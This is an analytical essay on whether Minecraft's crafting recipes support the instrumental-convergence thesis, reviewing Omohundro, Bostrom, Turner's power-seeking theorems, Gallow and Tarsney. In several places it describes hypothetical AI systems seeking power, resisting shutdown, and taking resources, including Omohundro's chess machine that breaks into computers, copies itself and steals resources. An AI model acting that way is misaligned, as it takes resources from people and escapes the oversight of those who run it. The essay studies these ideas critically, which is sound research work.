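# Is Minecraft's crafting economy a valid analogue for real-world convergent resource acquisition?

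## Minecraft's crafting rules and the claim about resources

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up, carry and assemble materials in a world made of cubes. The game has no required goal, which makes it convenient for testing artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers choose a goal, give it to an AI agent (a program that chooses actions one after another to reach an objective) and measure how far the agent gets.

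Three such agents might be placed in the same forest, one told to get a diamond, another to build a shelter, and the third to make a sword. All three would walk to a tree and start chopping, even though none of their instructions mentions wood.

The scene looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Convergent resource acquisition is the part of the thesis about gathering materials, energy, money or computing power, and much of the worry about advanced AI depends on it. If it holds, an AI system with a harmless goal could still compete with people for things they need. The question is whether Minecraft's economy of logs, stone and ore resembles the real one closely enough for the chopped trees to count as evidence.

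### How survival play works

The relevant mode is Survival. The player, human or AI, starts with no items in a randomly generated landscape. Almost everything there is a block of some material, such as dirt, stone, wood or ore. Hitting a block for long enough breaks it, and the player can pick up what it drops and store it in an inventory with a limited number of slots.

Crafting uses fixed recipes to turn items into other items. Players can make planks and sticks in the small inventory grid, but a pickaxe or a sword needs the larger grid of a crafting table, a block that the player makes and places. A furnace burns fuel to turn ore into metal or raw meat into cooked food. Each item takes ten seconds, according to Ronlab Wiki's *Smelting*, a copy of a page from the volunteer-written Minecraft Wiki.

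Tools come in tiers named after their material, and a tool's tier limits what a player can collect with it. A player who breaks stone by hand gets nothing, but a wooden pickaxe yields cobblestone. Collecting iron ore requires a stone pickaxe or better, according to Ronlab Wiki's *Stone Pickaxe*, and collecting diamond requires an iron one.

A full day and night lasts 20 minutes of real time. Hostile creatures appear in the dark: zombies, skeletons, large spiders, and the creeper, which walks up to the player and explodes. The player also has to eat. Players who lose all their health drop everything they are carrying and reappear at a spawn point, with five minutes to recover the items before they vanish. Materials stored in a chest stay there when the player dies, so a chest is the natural place to keep a reserve.

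### What an iron pickaxe costs

The iron pickaxe is the last tool a player needs before mining diamonds, a task AI researchers have long used as a target. In April 2025, Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* described how Dreamer, a Google DeepMind system, learned to find diamonds without watching any human play. Dreamer received a reward for each of 12 steps along the way. It took about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human.

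To make a pickaxe, the player first needs wood from a tree. One log makes four planks and two planks make four sticks, according to *The Ultimate Minecraft Beginner Guide*, a fan guide. A crafting table takes four planks. The Minecraft Wiki's recipe for every pickaxe from wood up to diamond is two sticks and three units of the tier's material, so a wooden pickaxe takes two sticks and three planks. The player uses it to mine 11 cobblestone: three for the head of a stone pickaxe and eight for a furnace, whose recipe is on a Fandom wiki. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore. Each block of ore smelts into one ingot, according to Fandom's *Iron ore*, and three ingots and two more sticks make an iron pickaxe.

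| Item | Planks | Cobblestone | Iron ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 | | |
| Head of the wooden pickaxe | 3 | | |
| Sticks for all three pickaxes | 4 | | |
| Head of the stone pickaxe | | 3 | |
| Furnace | | 8 | |
| Head of the iron pickaxe | | | 3 |
| Fuel for three ingots | 2 | | |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 3 |

The three pickaxes need six sticks, but sticks are made in fours, so the player makes eight and has two left over. The fuel figure comes from Ronlab Wiki's *Tutorial:Smelting*, which lists two planks as enough to smelt three items, the exact number needed here. The thirteen planks require four logs, which leaves three planks over. Tool wear should not change the total, since the Minecraft Wiki rates a wooden pickaxe at 60 uses and a stone one at 132.

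A player can make an iron pickaxe with only three logs. Using coal as fuel, which a wooden pickaxe can mine, reduces the wood needed to 11 planks, and three logs provide 12. Without coal, the player can burn the old wooden pickaxe to smelt one ingot, the two spare sticks to smelt another, and the twelfth plank to smelt the last. An agent with four logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore has everything it needs, and more wood would neither help it make the pickaxe nor get it a better one.

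The same arithmetic explains most of what happened in the forest. An iron sword takes two ingots and one stick, so it needs the same raw materials as the iron pickaxe, less one ore. Mining a diamond normally requires an iron pickaxe, so it takes the same materials plus a lot of digging. The shelter fits less well, because although a wooden door takes planks, a player in a hurry can dig into a hillside by hand and plug the hole with dirt, without using wood. Where the materials do overlap, the overlap comes from the crafting rules, so anyone who knows the recipes can predict the tree chopping, knowing only that the agents are competent.

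### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The real-world claim starts from physics. In a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his conclusion: "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The word "more" means that the claim also covers an agent that already has plenty of them.

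In *The superintelligent will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the argument from resources to a class of intermediate goals and limited it to sufficiently intelligent agents. Bostrom called an intermediate goal convergent if its "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would likely pursue such goals. Later work, including *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), formalized the idea in theorems about power, defined as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

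Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this step needs its own defense, because agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with a guaranteed getaway. Catastrophe would further require agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that they will.

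Minecraft's recipes bear only on whether resources are useful, not on the later steps in that chain. They show a stronger kind of usefulness than Bostrom's definition requires, because wood is necessary for crafting a pickaxe and doesn't just make it more likely.

### Required gathering, surplus gathering and taking

Required gathering means collecting exactly what a given goal needs. To make an iron pickaxe, the agent collects four logs, 11 cobblestone and three iron ore, then stops.

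Surplus gathering means collecting more than the current goal needs, as a reserve or to keep options open. The smallest example is collecting a fifth log when the pickaxe takes four. Minecraft's official guide *How to survive your first day* advises new players to collect 20 wood blocks before crafting anything, five times what the pickaxe takes. Some of that wood will go into a shelter and other tools before nightfall, so it is surplus for the pickaxe but not necessarily for the day. This is a problem for anyone who studies agents, because an observer who does not know the goal cannot tell whether the extra wood is a reserve or is needed.

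Taking means acquiring resources that another agent or person already holds or claims. In the text of a talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro imagined a machine built only to play chess and predicted that it would break into other computers, copy itself and "try to steal resources". The recipe for an iron pickaxe doesn't require taking anything from anyone. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary Minecraft world is the chest in a village toolsmith's house, which has a 41.2 percent chance of holding an iron pickaxe, according to the Minecraft Wiki. An agent that takes one can skip gathering the logs, stone and ore, and the villagers won't respond.

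Omohundro's warning is about an AI program that keeps acquiring computing time after it has enough for its task, or that breaks into other people's machines to get it. A program that rents only the computing time its task requires does not raise this concern. A pickaxe recipe shows only required gathering. To test for surplus gathering, an experimenter would have to count the logs the agent collects and see whether it continues after it has enough for the pickaxe.

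Even an agent with so modest a goal may have a small reason to keep gathering resources. Arbital gives a condition under which an agent would want every joule of energy within reach: for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected payoff. A machine that maximizes paperclips meets this condition, since more energy means more paperclips. The goal of owning one iron pickaxe seems to fail it at the fifth log, which the agent doesn't need for crafting. But Arbital also applies the condition to the similarly limited goal of keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, where the machine can always use more energy on fortifications and repairs to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. Similarly, an agent may die on its way to the iron and lose its planks, and spare logs in a chest would then save it some time. Their value depends on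 how dangerous the trip is, how long the agent has, and how quickly it could chop down another tree, so they are worth very little in a forest by daylight.

According to Arbital, an agent would gather just the minimum resources only if its goals could be achieved with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and its objective also penalized large effects on the world. Arbital treats such agents as special cases that somebody would have to build on purpose.

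The same entry uses pickaxes as an example of a strategy too specific to be convergent. "Acquire resources" is so broad that a plan without it will rarely do better, but some other method may well beat "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes." Inside Minecraft, the pickaxe strategy still serves a great many goals because the rules leave few other ways to get stone and metal.

### Four differences between the game and the world

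The usual doubts about the analogy concern four differences between Minecraft and the real world. Some could make Minecraft exaggerate real-world convergence, and others could make it hide convergence that would appear elsewhere.

- Designed recipes: Minecraft's developers chose what depends on what, including the rule, which the Minecraft Wiki dates to February 2010, that harder materials take better pickaxes.
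- Abundance: the terrain runs for 30 million blocks in every direction from the center of the world, so one agent's chopping leaves nobody short of wood.
- No owners: an agent alone in a fresh world has no one to buy the forest from, and no one to rob.
- Short episodes: Dreamer's developers reset its world every 30 minutes, or one and a half Minecraft days, which leaves a stockpile little time to pay off.

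## What theories of instrumental convergence predict for Minecraft

Minecraft's recipes let us predict what a player will gather for a known goal. Theories of instrumental convergence address the harder problem of predicting what an agent will do when its goal is unknown. The best-known mathematical attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and four colleagues. Turner later applied the same reasoning to a Minecraft player storing iron and coal, but eventually decided that the exercise had little bearing on real AI systems.

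### POWER as an average over goals

The mathematics uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The model has states, actions, and rules for how each action changes the state. A state in Minecraft would be a complete description of the world at one instant, including every block and the player's health and inventory. Chopping a log takes the player from a state with a whole tree to one with a gap in the trunk and a log in the inventory.

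A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Turner and his colleagues fix the environment and ask which action would be optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

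They measure how much a state lets an agent do by averaging over goals. For each reward function R, they take the best discounted total that any policy could collect from state s onward, written V*(s, γ). Then they average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

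Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or step to a neighboring state and stay there, it can choose the higher of two draws, so the starting state's POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, POWER is 3/4. Each extra option adds less than the one before, so a tenth option raises POWER only from 9/10 to 10/11.

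The average over goals describes the view of an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. The agent itself has only one goal, so the definition doesn't imply that agents will head for high-POWER states. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment where they mostly don't. Going northeast is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, even though it leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and going north leads to one with 3/4.

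### The symmetry argument

Turner and his colleagues connect POWER to behavior by comparing each goal with its rearrangements. A gridworld (a toy environment made of squares) from a later blog post by Turner shows how this works. The agent starts in the middle and can go left or right, with no way back. The left side has a blank square and a triangle, and the right side has a blank square, a circle and a star. The agent can stop on any square, and it wants the highest average reward per step in the long run.

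Suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with weights of 10, 5 and 0. Of the six ways to assign those weights to the three shapes, two give the triangle the 10, and the agent goes left. In the other four, it goes right. Each weighting that favors left can be turned into two that favor right, by swapping the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's. The same swaps work for other weights, so going right is optimal for at least 2/3 of the rearrangements of any weighting.

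"Most" here means most rearrangements, counted equally. A designer who always puts the 10 on the triangle will get an agent that always goes left. The share also changes with what the reward can depend on. If each square had its own reward, including the blank ones, there would be two stopping places on the left and three on the right, and the theorem would guarantee only that at least half of the reward functions favor right.

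The argument doesn't work for some kinds of goals. In another of Turner's gridworlds, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two map coordinates. Going left leads to squares with negative coordinates, and going right leads to squares with positive ones. An agent with a weight of −1 on each coordinate goes left. Because the two weights are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so this goal has no partner that favors going right.

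These theories apply most clearly to survival. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, while one that keeps running can still reach many, so most reward functions favor running if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Dead players in Minecraft reappear, so death is permanent only if the experimenter ends the episode when the player dies.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures but does not prove that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." A smaller result in the paper suggests that common materials add very little POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. A player who has chopped a log can put it back, and one who hasn't can chop it in a few seconds, so they have almost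 the same POWER when γ is close to 1. A diamond takes many more steps to replace, so holding one could make a bigger difference.

### Turner's iron and coal

In the same blog post, Turner imagined training a Minecraft agent that gets a single score after two in-game days, or 40 minutes of play:

a × (iron ore in chests within 100 blocks of the starting point) + b × (coal in the same chests)

The weights a and b define the goal. Turner keeps the learning method the same and asks what sort of player it would produce for different weights.

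If both weights are zero, every game earns the same score, so training has nothing to reinforce and the agent keeps its random initial behavior. Turner predicts that this agent won't seek power. Few sequences of actions make a Minecraft player more powerful, and nothing steers the agent toward them.

If both weights are negative, the agent does best by leaving the chests empty. An untrained agent that acts at random will almost never put ore in a chest, so it already has the top score and learns very little. Turner predicts that it won't hoard and expects no other strong tendency.

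If at least one material has a positive weight, each piece of it in the chests raises the score. Turner predicts that a good enough learning process will then tend to produce agents that stay alive, and that no weighting with a positive value will tend to produce agents that fail to empower themselves. "Good enough" is a demanding condition, because the agent can't learn anything from the score until it gets some ore into a chest.

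The recipes determine what an agent would have to gather to empower itself. A chest takes eight planks, a crafting table four, the head of a wooden pickaxe three, and four sticks two, for a total of 17 planks, or five logs. An agent that values only coal and one that values only iron would therefore begin with the same five logs, and the iron collector would add three cobblestone for a stone pickaxe. Both agents converge on wood, but they are required to gather all of it.

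An agent with a positive weight on iron hoards it as a final goal, so its pile of ore is not evidence of instrumental convergence. Only the means of getting the ore could count as evidence, such as collecting wood, making tools and staying alive. Even staying alive matters less than it seems to, because a player who puts the last load in a chest in minute 39 loses nothing by dying in minute 40. A player who is far from home and carrying nothing might even benefit from dying, since death quickly returns them to the starting point.

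The example also shows how much depends on which goals count as plausible. If coin flips decided whether each weight was positive or negative, three in four agents would have at least one positive weight. Swapping two negative weights never produces a hoarder, just as swapping the two negative coordinate weights never made the agent go right. Real designers almost always reward a Minecraft agent for having or making something, so nearly all of their agents will have a reason to gather, but this is due to the designers' choices as well as to the game.

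### Turner's change of mind

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the post with the gridworlds and the Minecraft example. He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct but now called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment," the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

His main reason was that the post treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In training, reward sets how strongly each experience changes the network. This makes some behavior more likely, but the trained agent need not have reward, or whatever the reward function measures, as its goal. An agent trained on the iron score might learn to repeat a route that usually ended at a chest, and keep walking it after somebody removed the chest.

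Turner also objected that real policies are not optimal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier made this point to him, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and so reveals little about agents that people can build. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that failing to listen had been a serious error, though he still thought the theorems had some relevance to agents that plan with internal goals.

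By the time Turner added the note, he and Tadepalli had already replaced the assumption of optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a utility function or the weights in a reward, is retargetable toward a larger set of outcomes if, whenever its settings make it choose from a smaller set, swapping parts of the settings makes it choose from the larger one. If n different swaps always work and never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

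Turner and Tadepalli's simplest case is the arcade game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes: the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Four of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes favor staying alive, as in the gridworld. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the condition, but one that always picks the ghost does not. Picking a random outcome is different from pressing random keys, and they compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random.

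The closest parallel to Minecraft is Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They consider agents whose final score adds a fixed weight for each item they hold. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the weights. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword, while the first room has only a key. If such an agent stays in the first room, its weights must favor the key, and swapping the weights of the key and the sword makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to make more similar instrumental choices.

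An agent that can't work out how to make a crafting table won't converge on wood whatever its goal, so its aimless wandering isn't evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, convergence should increase as agents get better at the game. An agent that follows typed instructions also seems retargetable in their sense, since changing the instruction from "get a diamond" to "build a shelter" changes where it ends up.

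Their result still covers only tendencies across settings, and they list cases where it does not apply or gives little cause for concern, such as an AI system that shares human interests or one that nobody can retarget. Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic power-seeking extend to the original theorem, the standard example in this line of work.

### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires concern complete ways things could turn out, including what the agent itself did, so an agent in Minecraft might want iron or might want never to have swung a pickaxe.

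With random desires like these, much of the convergence disappears. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favor either, even if one act would make the agent much richer. With three acts, such as chopping a tree, wandering off or standing still in Minecraft, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being the best.

The gridworld result was different because the agent's goals could depend only on the shape it ended up on. Turner also found that convergence depends on which goals are allowed. When utility can depend on the agent's full record of actions and observations, convergence vanishes, because every goal that favors surviving has a corresponding goal that favors dying. Convergence is strong when utility depends only on what the agent observes, and moderate when utility is a sum of rewards for states. Much of the disagreement between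 Turner's early work and Gallow is therefore about which goals to count.

Gallow does find three biases that remain when an agent's desires are chosen at random. The agent leans toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He illustrates the third bias with a game that offers a different prize each day. The agent can take the prize and stop, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them, it will take the first prize only one time in ten.

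Chopping a tree is a bit like waiting for the next prize, because it lets the player put off deciding between a door, a sword and a boat. A random goal is more likely to require something the player has yet to make than to be complete already. The bias against chance could easily discourage gathering resources, since a player who digs into a hillside and blocks the entrance has a fairly predictable future compared with one who goes into a cave for iron. Desire preservation has no counterpart in the ordinary game, because nothing in it can change what the player wants.

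A bias toward keeping choices open can also lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias favors roulette because more of the possible plans include it. In Minecraft, the same bias could lead a player to leave a sealed room for a cave full of creepers.

Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely." For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion will pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false, and that it at best weakly supports predictions of catastrophe.

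His assumption of random desires is deliberately extreme, and no Minecraft experiment comes close to it. Researchers ask agents for diamonds, houses and swords, and never ask them to avoid chopping wood. His results are useful as a baseline. If nearly every agent in an experiment gathers wood, random desires can't explain it, so the cause must involve the goals the researchers chose or the rules of the game.

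### Tarsney on absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also starts from random goals but finds more support for instrumental convergence. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, though not certain to. If that position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost surely choose it, even if getting there carries a small risk. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could have this effect, though he admits that this idealizes them.

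Collecting a log fails the weaker condition only because chopping takes time. The player can always drop the log, so having it rules out nothing that was possible before, but a player who wants to reach the coast by noon is slightly worse off for having stopped to chop. Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

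His proof compares two abilities. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first ability lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first ability, because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the second ability gives it at most a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second ability, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

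A Minecraft player with a little iron has to choose between armor and a pickaxe. Armor mainly helps prevent death, while a pickaxe mainly makes certain good outcomes possible, such as mining diamonds. Which gives the player more power depends on whether they would be happy with almost any outcome or only with a diamond.

The ranking problem matters much less when an agent has a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, and where seeking power is risky and closes off other ways of living.

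A lone Minecraft player has no opponents and, with unlimited time, could rebuild almost any part of the map. This is true even of a player with empty hands, so over a long enough game, gathering resources adds little to what the player can eventually do. In a short episode, the player is nowhere near absolute power, and a few tools make a large difference.

Minecraft's Creative mode offers something close to absolute power, because the player has unlimited blocks and creatures can't do any harm. An experimenter could start agents in Survival mode, give them unrelated building goals, and let them use the command that switches to Creative. Tarsney's argument predicts that most would use it, unless they objected to cheating. This would be a better test than tree chopping, because no recipe requires the command.

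### What an experiment could measure

The predictions about skill are the easiest to test. Researchers could train weak and strong learners on many weightings of iron and coal, then count how many stay alive and how many gather wood. Learners would gather wood mostly because the recipes require it, so researchers should also look for behavior that no recipe demands, such as avoiding creepers or storing extra food. If these behaviors didn't become more uniform across learners as skill increased, that would be evidence against Turner and Tadepalli's prediction.

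Researchers could test how much convergence depends on the choice of goals by giving one capable agent two sets of tasks. The first would describe things to own or build, and the second would include tasks about conduct, such as walking in a circle until sunset or never breaking a block. If the agent gathered much less wood on the second set, that would show that the convergence in ordinary Minecraft experiments comes partly from the kinds of tasks people tend to set.

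A third experiment could measure surplus gathering directly. One group of agents would learn its goal at dawn, and another would know only the list of possible goals until noon. Until then, the best strategy for an agent in the second group would be to improve its average prospects across the list, which is close to what POWER measures. Any logs it collected beyond what its eventual goal required would show how much it valued keeping its options open. But this result would apply to agents that don't yet know their goals, and the worry about advanced AI also covers agents that do.

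An ordinary solo game can't test whether agents protect their goals or resist being switched off, because the researcher's controls are outside the world the agent can affect. It also can't test the conjecture that agents accumulate resources at others' expense, because the player is alone. Even when there are several agents, one agent's power doesn't always limit another's. Tarsney gives the example of a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, so that everyone has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power probably does limit another's when they want different things and won't defer.

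Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. A Minecraft experiment could show what goal one training method instilled in one agent, for example by removing the chest and watching whether the agent still walks to where it was. The experiment couldn't show how often other training methods, used on other systems for other purposes, would produce goals that make extra resources worth having.

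## The hand-designed recipe graph

Minecraft agents with different goals chop wood because the game's rules place wood near the start of most crafting chains. If the developers had written different rules, the same agents would have gathered other things. Their behavior is therefore evidence about the real world only to the extent that the real economy has a similar structure.

### Counting what goals depend on

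*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipes as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. Each item is a point, and each link from one item to another is labeled with how many units of the first a player needs to obtain the second. For example, the link from iron ingots to the iron pickaxe is labeled 3, and the link from sticks to the pickaxe is labeled 2. Following the links backward from the pickaxe leads to logs, stone and ore.

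A graph like this has trouble with alternatives. A torch takes a stick and either coal or charcoal, so it doesn't depend on coal, even though most players use coal. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem in a benchmark that grades each item by how well hidden its materials are. Where a recipe accepts several ingredients, it counts the easiest one to find. It grades the recipe by its hardest ingredient and the item by its easiest source, and repeats the calculation until the grades stop changing. The same logic works for hub resources, the inputs that a large share of goals depends on. An item depends on wood only if every way of getting it uses wood.

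The share of goals that depend on a resource r is then:

hub share of r = sum over all goals g of w(g) × D(g, r)

Here w(g) is the weight of goal g in the mix, and the weights add up to 1. D(g, r) is 1 if an agent can't achieve g without r, and 0 otherwise.

The table below applies this to 20 goals for a player who starts with nothing and follows the usual mining and crafting routes, without looting chests or trading.

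| What the goal requires | Goals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Wooden door, boat, bow, torch | 4 |
| Wood and stone | Furnace, stone sword | 2 |
| Wood, stone and iron | Iron pickaxe, bucket, shears, compass, diamond, jukebox | 6 |
| None of the three | Walk 1,000 blocks, dig up ten blocks of dirt, find a village, pick ten flowers, get leather, climb a mountain, swim across a lake, survive one night | 8 |

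Wood is necessary for 12 of the 20 goals, stone for eight and iron for six. Some of these needs are indirect. A diamond contains no iron, but mining it takes an iron pickaxe.

These shares depend heavily on who writes the list. Lee and colleagues tested their agent on 67 goals from an earlier benchmark of long tasks, then on larger sets of 100 and 120. Counting the requirements of all these goals in the same way gives the last three rows here:

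| Mix of goals | Wood | Stone | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 goals, equally weighted | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Only the 12 goals that need wood | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Those 12 goals given a fifth of the weight | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues' 67 goals | 100% | 84% | 72% |
| Their 100 goals | 98% | 67% | 50% |
| Their 120 goals | 98% | 73% | 58% |

Iron's share falls from 72 to 50 percent because most of the first 33 added goals, such as leather boots, bookshelves and stone stairs, don't need it. It rises again because the next 20 all do. Wood's share barely changes because only two goals in the larger sets don't need wood: leather, which a player can get by killing a cow, and flint, which comes from digging gravel by hand.

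Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence calls a strategy convergent if at least 90 percent of workable goals seem to favor it, counting every such goal that can be written as a program between 20 and 1,000 bits long. The entry describes the threshold as arbitrary. Wood passes 90 percent on all three of the researchers' lists but reaches only 60 percent on the list of 20, which includes walking and swimming. Nobody has a natural way to weight Minecraft goals, so none of these percentages is the true one. But they do show that a benchmark made up of items will produce agents that converge on wood almost by construction.

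The count also includes a resource only when a goal is impossible without it. Crossing a lake doesn't count as needing wood, because an agent can swim, even though a boat would be faster. Counting every goal that wood helps with would raise wood's share and would be closer to Bostrom's definition of a convergent goal, which refers to improving an agent's chances.

### A narrow trunk

The obvious objection is that Minecraft's designers made progress depend on a narrow sequence of items, so agents converge on wood because of how the game was designed. In Yi and colleagues' benchmark, for example, one task is to activate an End portal, which leads to the game's final area. The benchmark scores 22 milestones in order, beginning with a log, planks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe and cobblestone. Iron, diamond and obsidian come later, followed by a trip through another dimension. Players can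 skip some steps by looting chests, but agents rarely do. In 600 runs with six language models, only one run got past the diamond stage without holding a diamond.

The same benchmark gives a sense of how much the trunk matters. Yi and colleagues tested each agent with tools that could use only what it had seen or touched, and again with tools that could also locate nearby buried ore it had never seen. On the portal task, the model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash reached the diamond stage in 90 percent of runs with the extra knowledge and 32 percent without it. On a second task, which was to collect as many different kinds of items as possible in any order, losing the extra knowledge reduced its average only from 133 kinds to 119. The second task also allowed twice as much game time, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference makes sense. An agent that can't find diamonds is stuck on the portal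 task, but on the second task it can still collect other items, such as stairs.

Much of the game does not depend on the deeper part of the trunk. Agents in the item-collecting runs obtained 553 kinds of items. Yi and colleagues classify 287 of them as available from surface materials, 102 as dependent on creatures or loot, and 164 as dependent on ores, deep blocks or other dimensions. Their classification does not count the tools needed to mine the materials. A stone slab, for example, counts as a surface item with no wood in it, although a player normally needs a wooden pickaxe to get the stone. Wood is a much smaller hub if we count only an item's ingredients than if we also count the tools.

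Designers of research games sometimes give different goals the same requirements on purpose. Hafner's *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* introduced Crafter, a simplified survival game with 22 achievements for testing AI agents. The game tests whether agents can reuse skills, and Hafner's examples include repeatedly collecting wood and stone. Such a test needs many goals that call for the same skill, so the game is working as planned when an agent chops wood on the way to several achievements.

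### Rewiring the game

A designer could rewrite Minecraft so that every item had its own raw material. Boats would come from reeds, swords from a blue crystal, and compasses from a kind of moss. Players could collect all of these by hand and craft with them anywhere, so they wouldn't need a pickaxe or a crafting table first.

The change could use an existing kind of agent and leave most of the game intact. It would mean editing Minecraft's recipes, which are kept in data files, and the rules about which pickaxe breaks which block. Manson's *How Minecraft Stores Crafting Recipes* counts 198 recipes for the stonecutter and 70 for smelting, among others. Lee and colleagues made a milder change of this kind by swapping individual ingredients in a text version of the game.

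Twelve agents pursuing the 12 goals that used to need wood would then each seek a different material. No material would be necessary for more than one of the 20 goals, so the highest hub share would be 5 percent. The agents would no longer converge on wood, even though their intelligence and goals would be unchanged.

Changing the game world could also increase convergence without any change in the agents. If the player started on an island surrounded by lava, with trees as the only building material, then walking far and finding a village would require wood too.

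This is a strong objection to treating the tree chopping as a discovery about minds, but some convergence would remain in the rewired game. All 12 agents would still have to eat and avoid creepers, and they would still get more done in daylight than in darkness. These shared needs come from the survival rules, so the designer would have to change those as well as the recipes to remove all convergence.

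### Whether the real economy has hubs

Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept most of this. The thesis was always about environments as well as agents, and agents' subgoals will overlap more in some environments than in others. Minecraft shows what competent agents do when many goals depend on the same few resources, but it can't show whether the real world is structured that way.

In Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to expect agents with different goals to pursue similar strategies. He imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and find huge metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The explorers don't know whether the builders were making cars or computers, but they can guess that somebody built the structure on purpose, because so many purposes involve moving materials and energy.

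Yudkowsky then compares two goals, making diamonds and making paperclips. The products may have nothing in common, since a diamond might contain no iron. But both factories need energy, and he claims that the best way of delivering it to one will probably be close to the best for the other. He doesn't claim that superconducting cables are the best way.

Diamonds and paperclips already have different raw materials, as boats and swords do in the rewired game, yet the two factories still converge. In Minecraft, separating the raw materials removes nearly all the overlap in what agents gather because digging, carrying and crafting use almost nothing except food and time. Smelting is the main step that burns fuel. Every real production process uses energy, so energy would still be a hub even if every product had its own raw material.

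Yudkowsky argues from physics and engineering, without measurements, but economists have measured how much industries rely on one another. In *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) used tables of what American industries buy from one another to measure each industry's importance as a supplier, adding up its shares of the other industries' inputs. Most industries supply little, and a few supply a great deal. Among the larger suppliers, importance roughly follows a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. Of the industries above some high threshold of importance, about one in 24 is at least ten times as important as the threshold. If importance followed a bell curve, practically none would be.

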